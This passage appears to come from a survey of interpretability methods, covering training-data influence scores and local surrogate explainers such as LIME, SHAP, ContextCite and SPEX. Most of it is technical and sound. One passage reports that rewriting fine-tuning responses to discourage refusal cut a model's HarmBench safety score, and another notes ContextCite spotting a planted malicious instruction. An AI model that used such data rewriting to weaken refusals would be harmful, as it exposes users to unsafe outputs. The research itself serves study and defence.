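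The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model reads. The team tested grammar with pairs of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and counted a model as right if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. The removal generally lowered accuracy. In the largest model, accuracy on words like "anymore", which normally need a negation, fell from 86 to 54 percent, close to chance. The exception was sentences like "There are few cars", which the larger models still handled well, perhaps because the filter had missed some cases.

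Facts were much harder to remove. The team kept only facts whose two entities, such as Paris and France, appeared together at least ten times in the corpus. It then removed every sentence naming both, and sentences naming only one if that entity was not too common. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 points for a model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and by 3.2 points for one trained on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia model lost 261 facts, but judging from the figures, this was partly offset by roughly 160 others that it gained. Removing "Warsaw", for example, also removed a wrong answer that had competed with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

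The researchers ranked each training sentence by its influence on the right sentence minus its influence on the wrong one. The table gives the best result among three methods for the 5.6-billion-token model and the Wikipedia model.

| Property | Top ten sentences with the property | Compared with BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 86% | Better |
| Question word order ("Which girls ran?") | Up to 51% | About the same |
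| "Anymore" and similar words | Up to 51% | Better |
| "Himself", "herself" | 30% | Worse (BM25 had 100%) |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 35% | Better |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Better |

Sentences about any one fact are a tiny fraction of the five million that the team searched, so even 26 percent is far above chance. BM25 is a word search, so it easily finds the reflexive pattern, where the two sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself". For facts, the subtraction puts BM25 at a disadvantage, because it cancels the words that the right and wrong statements share and leaves only the answer. BM25 did substantially better on facts when it ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

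K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns. TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, did best on facts, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. For two of the patterns, reflexives and words like "anymore", the ranking worked well only with the subtraction, which requires a matching wrong sentence. This limits the ranking's practical use, because someone investigating an ordinary output may not have one.

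Many of the other top sentences were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" lacks a reflexive pronoun but links "boy" with a masculine word. For Wikipedia facts, 66 percent of K-FAC's top sentences named only one of the two entities, and 19 percent named both. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked highly, probably because the method scales all gradients to the same length, so a single name counts for more in a short text.

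A sentence that only mentions Paris may have helped the model answer "Paris" just by making the name more common. The precision figures count such a sentence as a miss, even where the filter had removed it along with the others. They therefore measure how often influence finds explicit statements of a fact, and may understate how often it finds true causes. Sindlinger and colleagues describe other work that also suggests this. When researchers removed influential sentences that lacked the grammatical pattern under study, accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of random sentences.

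### Invented facts and diluted scores

A model can learn a real fact from many places, which makes its source hard to establish. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on facts they had invented. In one task, documents described new functions that always return the same value. In another, documents gave arbitrary rules for sending objects to different queues. The researchers varied the number of documents per fact and measured recall. If 50 documents supported a fact, recall was the share of those documents that the method ranked in its top 50.

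On the function task, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and the other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. When the team added irrelevant documents phrased like the queries, TRAK's recall dropped to nearly zero. BM25 did well in all these settings because the functions had unique names.

One cause is that a document's gradient is the average of the gradients at its tokens, and only a few tokens may carry the fact. Suppose two tokens in a relevant 100-token document each score 1 for the query and the others score 0. The document's average is 0.02, so an irrelevant document whose tokens all score 0.03 would rank above it. If the method averages only the ten highest token scores, the relevant document gets 0.20 and the irrelevant one still gets 0.03.

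The usual training loss makes this worse. Cross-entropy, $-\log p$, depends on the probability $p$ that the model gives to the correct next token. Yu and colleagues replaced it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, when calculating gradients. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

With cross-entropy, a token that the model predicts with 99 percent confidence keeps 1 percent of its log-odds gradient, while one predicted with 20 percent confidence keeps 80 percent. The tokens that state a fact the model has learned well therefore contribute very little gradient. The same weighting toward badly fitted examples brings outliers to the top of influence lists.

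The two changes work best together. The table shows the recall of Grad-Dot, a simple comparison of gradients, with 50 documents per fact and added distractors.

| Loss used for the gradients | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Making both changes raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points for six methods, averaged over all settings. But higher recall doesn't necessarily mean better estimates of leave-one-out effects. If 50 documents contain the same fact, removing one probably changes little, so a method could estimate that effect correctly and still fail this test.

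Yu and colleagues therefore also removed groups of top-ranked documents from FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark of real facts, and retrained the model. When they removed the largest group, the change of loss increased the drop in accuracy from 8 to 40 percent for TRAK, and both changes together increased it from 30 to 46 percent for EK-FAC. This is stronger evidence than recall that the new scores find documents the model depends on. Choosing the top tokens made little difference here, and in real use nobody would know in advance how many tokens to keep. All the answers on the invented facts were single tokens, so it is unclear how well the changes would work for long answers.

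### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

If influential examples shape a behaviour, changing their weight should change the behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on four language models with between one and seven billion parameters. The main behaviour was abstention, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the instruction-response pairs in a fine-tuning dataset, then took 2.5 percent of the data from each end of the ranking, the examples supposedly most helpful and most harmful for abstention. They retrained the models after deleting a group, doubling its weight, or rewriting its responses. They kept the order of the data the same and used randomly chosen examples as a control.

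Deleting or upweighting the influential examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and trying other weights did not help. Rewriting the responses in those examples to decline to answer made the models abstain more, and rewriting them to answer made the models abstain less. Rewriting random examples had smaller effects in both cases.

The team also tested whether the seven-billion-parameter model refused harmful requests. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a benchmark for such requests on which higher scores indicate a safer model.

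| Change | Supposedly helpful | Supposedly harmful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Upweight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Upweighting the "helpful" examples lowered the score and upweighting the "harmful" ones raised it, the opposite of what the influence scores predicted. Deleting either group lowered the score less than deleting random examples did. The differences are small and may be noise, but they don't support the labels.

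The rewriting results suggest that the ranking finds places where new responses teach the behaviour effectively. Luo and colleagues see them as evidence that influence functions find examples with hidden leverage, but a rewritten response is new training data, so its effect doesn't show that the original response caused anything. Deletion is the more relevant test for explaining a model, and the ranking did poorly on it. Yu and colleagues had more success with deletion, perhaps because a fact depends on fewer documents than a general habit such as declining to answer.

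### Agreement between methods

If several methods found the real sources, their rankings of training examples should be similar. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text similarity measured by a separate model, or shared words.

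Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately well, but methods that used different kinds agreed little. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a task where guessing is right 50 percent of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only when both methods used the same kind of information.

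By this pairwise test, gradient similarity and influence functions agreed well, although their full rankings had almost no correlation. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that one method can sometimes substitute for another despite a low rank correlation. However, they fitted a separate prediction rule for each query, and such a rule can reverse a ranking. Two methods that ranked the documents in exactly opposite orders would therefore pass the test, even though a user who read only the top of each list would see different documents.

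### What an influence list supports

An influence list is a reasonable place to look for the training examples behind an output. Its top entries are often related to the query, and in some experiments removing them as a group damaged the model's knowledge. But the list does not show that a particular document caused an output, or that the output would have been different without it. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken attributions could lead to unfair payments to copyright holders or undeserved blame.

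BM25 takes less compute than influence methods and is often as good at finding training documents that state a fact. But it returns the same list for every model trained on the corpus, so it can't show which of those documents a given model learned from. The best available check is to remove an influence method's top candidates together, retrain several times, and compare the results with those from removing random documents and from removing BM25's choices.

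Testing influence scores by retraining is practical only for fairly small models. The network experiments by Basu, Bae and their colleagues used image classifiers and other small networks, and the largest model that Sindlinger and colleagues trained was GPT-2 medium, with about 350 million parameters. The fine-tuned language models in the other studies had at most eight billion. Researchers have calculated influence scores for larger models, including one with 52 billion parameters, but repeatedly retraining models of that size to test the scores would be extremely expensive. Sindlinger and colleagues cite one study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

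## Fitting a simple model around one decision

Training examples can help explain where a model's behaviour came from, but people often want to know which parts of an input led to a particular output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME alters the input thousands of times, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple surrogate model to the results. It needs only the original model's outputs, so it works with any classifier.

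### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME first describes the input in components that a person can understand. These are the distinct words in a text, superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) in a photograph, or binned values such as "age between 20 and 30" in a table. The model being explained may use different features, such as long lists of numbers that represent words.

In this description, the original input $x$ becomes a list of ones, one for each component. A perturbation $z'$ is a copy of the list with some ones changed to zeros. To turn $z'$ back into an input $z$ that the model can process, LIME deletes the words or greys out the patches marked with zeros. In a table, it replaces the values marked with zeros with reference values or values drawn from a suitable distribution (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025, *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME and its variants).

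*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes LIME's default settings for text. For each perturbation, LIME draws the number of distinct words to remove, with every number equally likely, then picks that many at random and removes every occurrence of each. It creates 5,000 perturbations and records the model's output for each, usually the probability of the class being explained.

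Perturbations close to the original count for more. The similarity kernel sets their weights:

$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is the kernel's width, which controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. In the text version, the weight depends only on the share of distinct words removed. At the default width, a text missing a tenth of its distinct words gets a weight of 0.98, one missing half gets 0.50, and one missing nine tenths gets 0.02. Some heavily altered texts therefore still influence the local fit.

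LIME then looks for the surrogate that solves

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\Big[\,\Omega(g)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_x(z_i)\,\big(g(z'_i)-f(z_i)\big)^2\Big]$$

The black-box model is $f$, and $G$ is the family of permitted surrogates, here linear models that add up one coefficient for each component present. The sum over the $N$ perturbations is the surrogate's weighted squared error. The complexity penalty, $\Omega(g)$, is zero if the surrogate uses at most $K$ components and infinite otherwise. The explanation, $\xi(x)$, is the surrogate that minimises the error plus the penalty.

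Trying every set of $K$ components would take too long, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and so sets many to zero. It then fits a model to the chosen components by weighted least squares and shows the user the resulting coefficients. With 5,000 perturbations, producing an explanation on a laptop took under 3 seconds for a random forest of 1,000 trees, and producing one for a large image network took about 10 minutes.

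Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94 percent of held-out posts, but the explanation of one prediction gave large coefficients to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. Anyone who knows the subject can see that this correlation is spurious. The researchers then tested whether people notice such problems, including in a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the photos.

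### A rule that a linear surrogate can't express

Suppose a model outputs 1 if the words A and B are both present and 0 otherwise, and the input consists of just those two words. Removing words gives four possible perturbations, counting the unchanged input. The table shows the outputs of the model and two linear surrogates for each. One surrogate is fitted with equal weights on all four perturbations. The other is fitted with a weight of 1 on the unchanged input, 0.25 on each single word, and 0.0625 on the empty text.

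| Words present | Model | Surrogate with equal weights | Surrogate with unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| A only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| B only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | −0.64 |

In this example, a word's coefficient is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. With equal weights, the average is 0.5 when A is present and 0 when it is absent, so A's coefficient is 0.5, and so is B's. With unequal weights, the original has a weight of 1 out of a total of 1.25 for perturbations that contain A, so the average with A present rises to 0.8, as do both coefficients.

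R-squared, the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate accounts for, rises from 0.67 with equal weights to 0.89 with unequal ones, but the surrogate is no closer to the rule. With unequal weights, the original text has 64 percent of the total weight, so a better fit there outweighs a much worse fit on the empty text, where the surrogate outputs −0.64 instead of 0.

With a coefficient of 0.8 for A, the surrogate's output falls by 0.8 whenever A is removed, whether or not B is present. In the original model, removing A changes the output only if B is present. No pair of coefficients can represent that condition, because a linear surrogate only adds up a separate contribution from each word. A model that added 0.8 for each word would get the same two coefficients.

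With equal weights, the rules "A and B" and "A or B" both yield coefficients of 0.5 and an R-squared of 0.67. They differ only in the surrogate's constant term, which explanations often leave out. Giving more weight to samples close to the original text separates the two rules, because removing one word from the original changes the result of "A and B" but not of "A or B". The coefficients for "A or B" then fall to 0.2.

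### The test of faithfulness

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses by applying it to models that people can read directly. They trained decision trees and sparse logistic regressions on book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to at most ten words per review. They then used LIME to list ten words for each review and measured recall, the share of the words used by the model that appeared in the list. Average recall was over 90 percent for both kinds of model on both datasets.

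A simpler procedure, which removes one word at a time, did much worse than LIME on the decision trees because removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged. LIME removes many words at once, which reveals more. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that, with enough perturbations, LIME gives large coefficients to the words that a simple decision tree depends on. They also show that the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, so LIME's explanation of a random forest is roughly the average of its explanations of the trees.

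Explaining a complex model is harder. The readable models used few enough words for LIME's list to hold them all, whereas a neural network may use hundreds. Those readable models' features were also the same words that LIME removes. A linear surrogate suits a logistic regression well because the regression adds up its evidence before converting it to a probability. Recall only measures whether the right words are on the list, so in the two-word example LIME would score 100 percent without showing how the words combine.

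### Kernel SHAP

Ribeiro and colleagues chose LIME's kernel because it seemed sensible. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that a different kernel makes the same regression produce Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a payoff among players. A component's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that component is added, over every order in which the components could be added. For the rule "A and B", adding the second word raises the output from 0 to 1. Each word is second in half the orders, so each gets 0.5.

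Their method, Kernel SHAP, fits a surrogate $g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i z'_i$ with no penalty on complexity and the weights

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $M$ is the number of components and $|z'|$ is the number present. With four components, a perturbation that keeps one or three gets a weight of 0.25, and one that keeps two gets 0.125. Unlike LIME's kernel, this one favours nearly empty inputs as much as nearly complete ones. The weight is infinite for the empty and the complete input, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on both.

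This is the source of additivity, which means that the base value $\phi_0$ plus all the contributions equals the model's output for the input. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. LIME doesn't guarantee it, and its surrogate with unequal weights gave 0.96 instead of 1. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only contributions of this additive form that have local accuracy and two other properties. The first is that missing components get zero. The second is that a component's contribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the component adds at least as much as before in every combination.

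Additivity guarantees that the base value and the contributions sum to the output, but removing a component doesn't necessarily lower the output by that component's contribution. Kernel SHAP explains the rules "A and B" and "A or B" identically, with a base value of 0 and a Shapley value of 0.5 for each component. Yet removing A lowers the output by 1 under "A and B" and doesn't change it under "A or B".

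Shapley values can be very poor at predicting the model's output on random perturbations. Suppose a model outputs 1 when three words are all present and 0 otherwise. Each word gets a Shapley value of one-third, so a surrogate that adds up the values of the words present predicts two-thirds when two are present, although the model outputs 0. Over all eight perturbations, the surrogate's R-squared is −0.90, which is worse than always predicting the average. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) notes that SHAP also had a negative R-squared in earlier experiments on language models.

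Additivity is also weak evidence of accuracy in practice. Thirty components have more than a billion combinations, so Kernel SHAP samples some of them and constrains the contributions to add up to the correct total. They do so even when the sample is too small to estimate any of them well. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, get better estimates by adding terms for combinations of features to the regression, then dividing each of these terms equally among its features to recover the Shapley values. For "A and B", this means finding the interaction and splitting it into 0.5 and 0.5. They also prove that pairing each sampled combination with its complement, a common technique, gives exactly the same estimates as including terms for all pairs of features.

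### What replaces a missing feature

Shapley values also depend on what the model receives in place of a missing feature. Fumagalli and colleagues list three options: a fixed baseline, values drawn from the data regardless of the features still present, and values consistent with those features. Suppose the bird classifier outputs 1 for water and 0 for land, and half the photographs show water. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the bill always matches the background. The contributions for a waterbird on water are as follows.

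| Replacement for a missing feature | Background | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline, a landbird on land | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Any value from the data | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| A value that fits the other feature | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each row adds up correctly from its base value, 0 in the first row and 0.5 in the others. In the last row, the bill gets half the credit although the classifier ignores it, because knowing the bill reveals the background. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values in this third way but usually approximate them in the second way. The approximation seems better here for finding out what a model uses, although it requires the model to process unnatural combinations such as a duck's bill on dry land.

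Carmichael and Scheirer ran a harder test than the recall test in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023). They built models whose output is a sum of known parts, some involving several features, and compared each explanation with the exact contributions. On 2,000 synthetic models, every method's errors grew as the number of features and interactions increased. On four real datasets, the average cosine distance from the true contributions (0 is perfect agreement in direction) ranged from 0.06 to 0.95 for LIME and was at most 0.05 for SHAP.

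SHAP clearly does better here, but the scoring is lenient on interactions. If a part of the model involves two features, Carmichael and Scheirer add the explanation's contributions for both and compare only the total, so contributions of 0.5 and 0.5 for "A and B" would count as correct.

### Removing sentences from a prompt

The same procedure can show which parts of a prompt a language model relied on. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) randomly deletes about half the sentences in the supplied text and measures how probable the model's original response is given the rest. After repeating this, it fits a linear surrogate with Lasso and uses each sentence's coefficient as its score.

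The surrogate predicts the log-odds of the response instead of its probability, because a sum of coefficients can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Lasso works well because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 deletions were enough to fit a surrogate for 98 sentences, and two sentences accounted for most of the response.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on question answering and news summaries with two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on the model's attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning, and removing one sentence at a time. Its scores also predicted the effects of random deletions well. When someone had planted a malicious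 instruction in the text, ContextCite ranked it first more than 95 percent of the time.

Random deletions help when a text states the same fact twice. Removing only one of the two sentences changes little, as with duplicate training examples. This is the "A or B" rule, and a surrogate fitted to random deletions gives each sentence some credit. But ContextCite has no kernel that gives more weight to nearly complete texts. With 98 sentences, nearly all random deletions leave between 39 and 59, so the scores describe how the model behaves when about half the text is missing.

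These scores identify the sentences that led to a response, which may not be the ones that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, that sentence should score highly. Citations written by the language model itself are usually meant to identify supporting sentences instead. ContextCite also measures the probability of the exact original wording, so a sentence can look important even if deleting it only leads the model to rephrase its answer.

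### Adding interactions

"Her acting never fails to impress" is positive because "never" and "fails" are combined. Methods that score each word separately can only mark both words as positive, which is misleading about each word on its own. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) use this example in *SPEX* to argue for surrogates that include interactions. Earlier methods could include interactions for only about 20 components because they listed every possible combination. A text of 100 words has about 75 million possible sets of five words.

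SPEX writes the model's output as a Fourier expansion. If $S$ is the set of components present, then

$$f(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

where $T$ runs over all sets of components and $F(T)$ is the coefficient of the interaction among the components in $T$. For two words, there are four coefficients.

| Rule | Constant | A | B | A with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
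| A or B | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Exactly one of them | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

A linear surrogate cannot distinguish the first two rules because they have the same coefficients for the single words, although their interactions have opposite signs. For the third rule, a linear surrogate with equal weights would give both words a coefficient of zero.

With $n$ components, there are $2^n$ coefficients, but SPEX assumes that only a few are large and that each of these involves few components. It chooses perturbations that sort the coefficients into groups and reveal only the sum of each group. If a group contains one large coefficient, SPEX can identify the components involved by running further sets of perturbations in which it switches chosen components between present and absent. The sum changes sign if the coefficient involves an odd number of the switched components. Testing 1,000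 components one at a time would take 1,000 such sets, but SPEX needs about 50 because it takes its switching patterns from an error-correcting code, a scheme for recovering messages from noisy signals. It then subtracts the coefficients it has found, which can leave other groups with a single large coefficient, and repeats the search.

Kang and colleagues measured fidelity as R-squared on 10,000 random perturbations of each input. For long inputs, SPEX's fidelity was up to 20 percent higher than that of methods that don't model interactions. On a question with 128 sentences of background text, its strongest three-way interaction was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. This match with the annotations makes the explanation plausible, but the fidelity scores are better evidence about the model.

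They also examined an altered version of the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle. In their version, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a language model from OpenAI, got it wrong 92.1 percent of the time. SHAP scored the two occurrences of "trolley" as the most harmful words. SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model had recognised the original puzzle and answered that instead. Replacing these words while keeping the logic would have tested this.

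### Fewer queries with ProxySPEX

SPEX needs about 20,000 model outputs to explain an input with 100 components, which takes a lot of computation for a large language model. ProxySPEX, from much the same team, needs roughly a tenth as many. Butler and colleagues noticed that important interactions are usually accompanied by smaller ones among the same components. If "never", "fails" and "impress" interact, for example, then "never" and "fails" probably do too. They examined 20 inputs from a sentiment task and 20 from an image-captioning task. When they dropped one component from each leading interaction, on average more than 80 percent of the resulting sets were also leading interactions.

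Gradient boosted trees learn patterns of this kind well because each split builds on earlier ones. ProxySPEX queries the language model on random perturbations, trains boosted trees to predict the outputs, and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. It keeps the largest coefficients and can refit them to the language model's outputs. Across four datasets, its fidelity was about 15 to 25 percent higher than a linear surrogate's fitted with Lasso. As the number of queries grew, ProxySPEX kept improving after the linear surrogate had stopped.

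The method does less well when two words affect the output only through their interaction, as in a rule that exactly one of them must be present. Neither word predicts the output alone, so splitting a tree on either one does not initially improve its fit. The explanations can also be hard to read. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 coefficients to keep the trees' full fidelity, which is too many interactions for anyone to read to understand one output. An explanation with a higher R-squared may therefore describe the model better without helping the person who asked for it.

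Butler and colleagues also used training images, rather than parts of an input, as components. They retrained a model on many subsets of these images, as in datamodels, and found groups of near-duplicates whose joint effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. An interaction can show this redundancy directly, whereas leave-one-out effects hide it.

ProxySPEX explains the trees, which may behave differently from the model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, address this by estimating the interactions in the trees' errors and adding them to the result. In tests on 54 datasets, their method, ProxySHAP, had lower error than both ProxySPEX and an interaction version of Kernel SHAP. The correction is noisy, so they recommend it mainly when there are fewer than 30 components, or when the number of queries is much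 larger than $n^{k-1}$, where $n$ is the number of components and $k$ is the largest number of components in an interaction. For three-way interactions among 1,000 words, that means far more than a million queries.

### Explaining a closed model through an open one

ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed response, which companies often don't provide for their closed models. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) instead uses a smaller open model to measure how removing parts of the prompt changes the probability of the closed model's text. This saves many queries, but the smaller model may rely on different parts of the prompt than the closed model does.

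*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) asks when such an explanation counts as evidence about the closed model. It reports that models of different sizes can have similar attention patterns but different attributions, so internal resemblance isn't enough. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) tested how well one model could find the sources behind another's actions. Some models that rarely reproduced the original action found the sources better than the model that had acted. But the test compared the results with sources that annotators had marked, and a model can find the relevant passage by understanding the task, even if the model that acted ignored it.

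### What the components leave out

However well a surrogate fits, it can only attribute a decision to the components someone has chosen. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone is a property of the whole photograph, so a list of present and absent patches can't express it. The networks that learned to tell bird species apart by JPEG compression would have the same problem. LIME could highlight the patches where compression left the clearest marks, but a viewer would see a wing or a beak there.

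LIME's explanations of text have similar gaps. Its components record which words are present, so they can't express a dependence on word order or on how often a word occurs. LIME also only deletes words, so it can't attribute an output to a missing word, such as a negation that would have reversed the prediction. In tabular data, a bin for ages 20 to 30 hides any change in the output between ages 22 and 28. Adding interaction terms doesn't remove these limits, because the terms combine the same components.

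Explanations with smaller components can show more detail, but they require more queries and are harder to read. ContextCite scores whole sentences, so it can't show that the model relied on a single date within a sentence. If the model answered from what it learned in training, all the sentences should score near zero, and identifying the source would require going back to the training data.

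## Why local surrogate explanations vary

LIME can return two different lists of features when it explains the same output of the same model twice. Part of the difference is due to chance, because each run draws new perturbations. Explanations also vary with choices such as how far the perturbations may differ from the input and what replaces a missing feature. Drawing more perturbations reduces the chance variation but not the effect of these choices.

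### Random perturbations

Suppose that, with unlimited perturbations, LIME would give income a coefficient of 0.12 and age a coefficient of 0.10. A real run uses a limited number, so each estimate has a standard error of, say, 0.02. If the errors are independent, the gap between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.028. The true gap of 0.02 is about 0.7 standard errors, so about 24 percent of runs would rank age above income.

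Halving the standard errors takes four times as many perturbations and lowers the share of reversed runs to about 8 percent. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a bound of the same form for a version of LIME that changes continuous features slightly instead of removing them. Fixing the random seed would make every run identical but would not make the ranking more likely to be correct.

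In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset. The model was a random forest, and each run used 1,000 perturbations and selected five features. Only three features appeared consistently. The researchers also compared 20 runs using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features two lists share by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67. The table gives the average index for lists of different lengths, and the results for a network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements at each of 24 time points.

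| Features in the list | LIME, cancer | S-LIME, cancer | LIME, sepsis | S-LIME, sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

In the cancer case, the same two features always ranked in the top two, but their order sometimes changed. For the sepsis patient, two lists of five features typically shared only about two.

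Some explanations are more stable. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 50 runs on each of two defendants, LIME consistently selected the same five features, including race and age.

### Deciding how many perturbations are enough

S-LIME, the method in the table, adjusts the number of perturbations to the case. Lasso adds features one at a time, choosing the one most correlated with the part of the output the surrogate doesn't yet explain. Before each addition, S-LIME tests whether the leading feature would probably beat the runner-up again on fresh perturbations. If the lead is too small, S-LIME estimates how many perturbations it needs and starts again. If the lead is half of what the test requires, it needs four times as many. S-LIME also needs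 an upper limit on perturbations, because no number of them would separate two equally important features.

That limit was 10,000 perturbations for the cancer case and 100,000 for the sepsis patients, compared with 1,000 for ordinary LIME. Much of the improvement in the table may therefore come from the larger samples. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a linear model with a few features may not suit a network of this kind, even if the linear model's coefficients are stable.

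BayesLIME, described by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, shows the user how uncertain each coefficient is by giving it a credible interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. If the intervals were 0.12 ± 0.04 for income and 0.10 ± 0.04 for age, a user could see that it is uncertain which feature has the larger coefficient. In tests on tabular data and images, the researchers treated coefficients calculated from 10,000 perturbations as the true values. The 95 percent intervals calculated from 100 perturbations contained those values between 91 and 97 percent of the time.

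BayesLIME can also estimate how many more perturbations it needs for a chosen level of certainty. At the lowest level Slack and colleagues tested, images of the digit 4 needed from 200 to 5,000, so a single default number will be too large for some inputs and too small for others. On photographs of French bulldogs, choosing the perturbations whose outputs the surrogate predicted with the least certainty stabilized the explanations within a couple of hundred model queries, while random sampling took more than 1,000. *Green LIME* (2025) replaces random sampling with perturbations chosen using the statistical theory of experimental design.

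A narrow interval means only that the sample was large enough. For the rule "A and B", more perturbations will shrink the intervals around LIME's two coefficients almost to zero, but if the perturbations are weighted equally, the surrogate will still output 0.75 where the model outputs 1. BayesLIME measures this mismatch separately.

### Stability scores

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposed two scores, each from 0 to 100, for the stability of repeated LIME runs. The Variables Stability Index is the average percentage of features shared by each pair of runs. If two runs select income, age and debt, and a third selects income, age and occupation, the three pairs share 100, 67 and 67 percent, so the index is 78. The Coefficients Stability Index measures how often the 95 percent confidence intervals for the same feature's coefficient overlap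 between runs.

The second index is lenient because, with standard errors of 0.02, two intervals overlap unless the estimates differ by more than 0.078. If the intervals are correct, more than 99 percent of pairs will overlap, even though age ranks above income in 24 percent of runs. Using fewer perturbations wouldn't lower the score, because the intervals would widen along with the errors. A low score therefore suggests a problem beyond ordinary sampling noise, such as a coefficient that changes with the other features LIME selects.

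Visani and colleagues tested the indices on a credit-scoring model trained on data from Italian lenders. Ten LIME runs on the same borrower agreed well under one combination of kernel width and penalty but disagreed under another. In a version of the model with 100 features, LIME gave many of them small and nearly equal coefficients. The researchers attribute this to the kernel. Distances between points become more alike as the number of features grows, so the kernel gives near and distant perturbations almost the same weight.

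More recent studies use other measures. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) ranks all the regions in an image by importance and averages the Spearman correlation between the rankings over every pair of runs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) measures how clearly the scores of different features separate over repeated runs. SHAP was perfectly stable by this measure on two datasets because its scores hardly changed between runs, but this doesn't show that the scores are correct.

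### How the kernel width changes a coefficient

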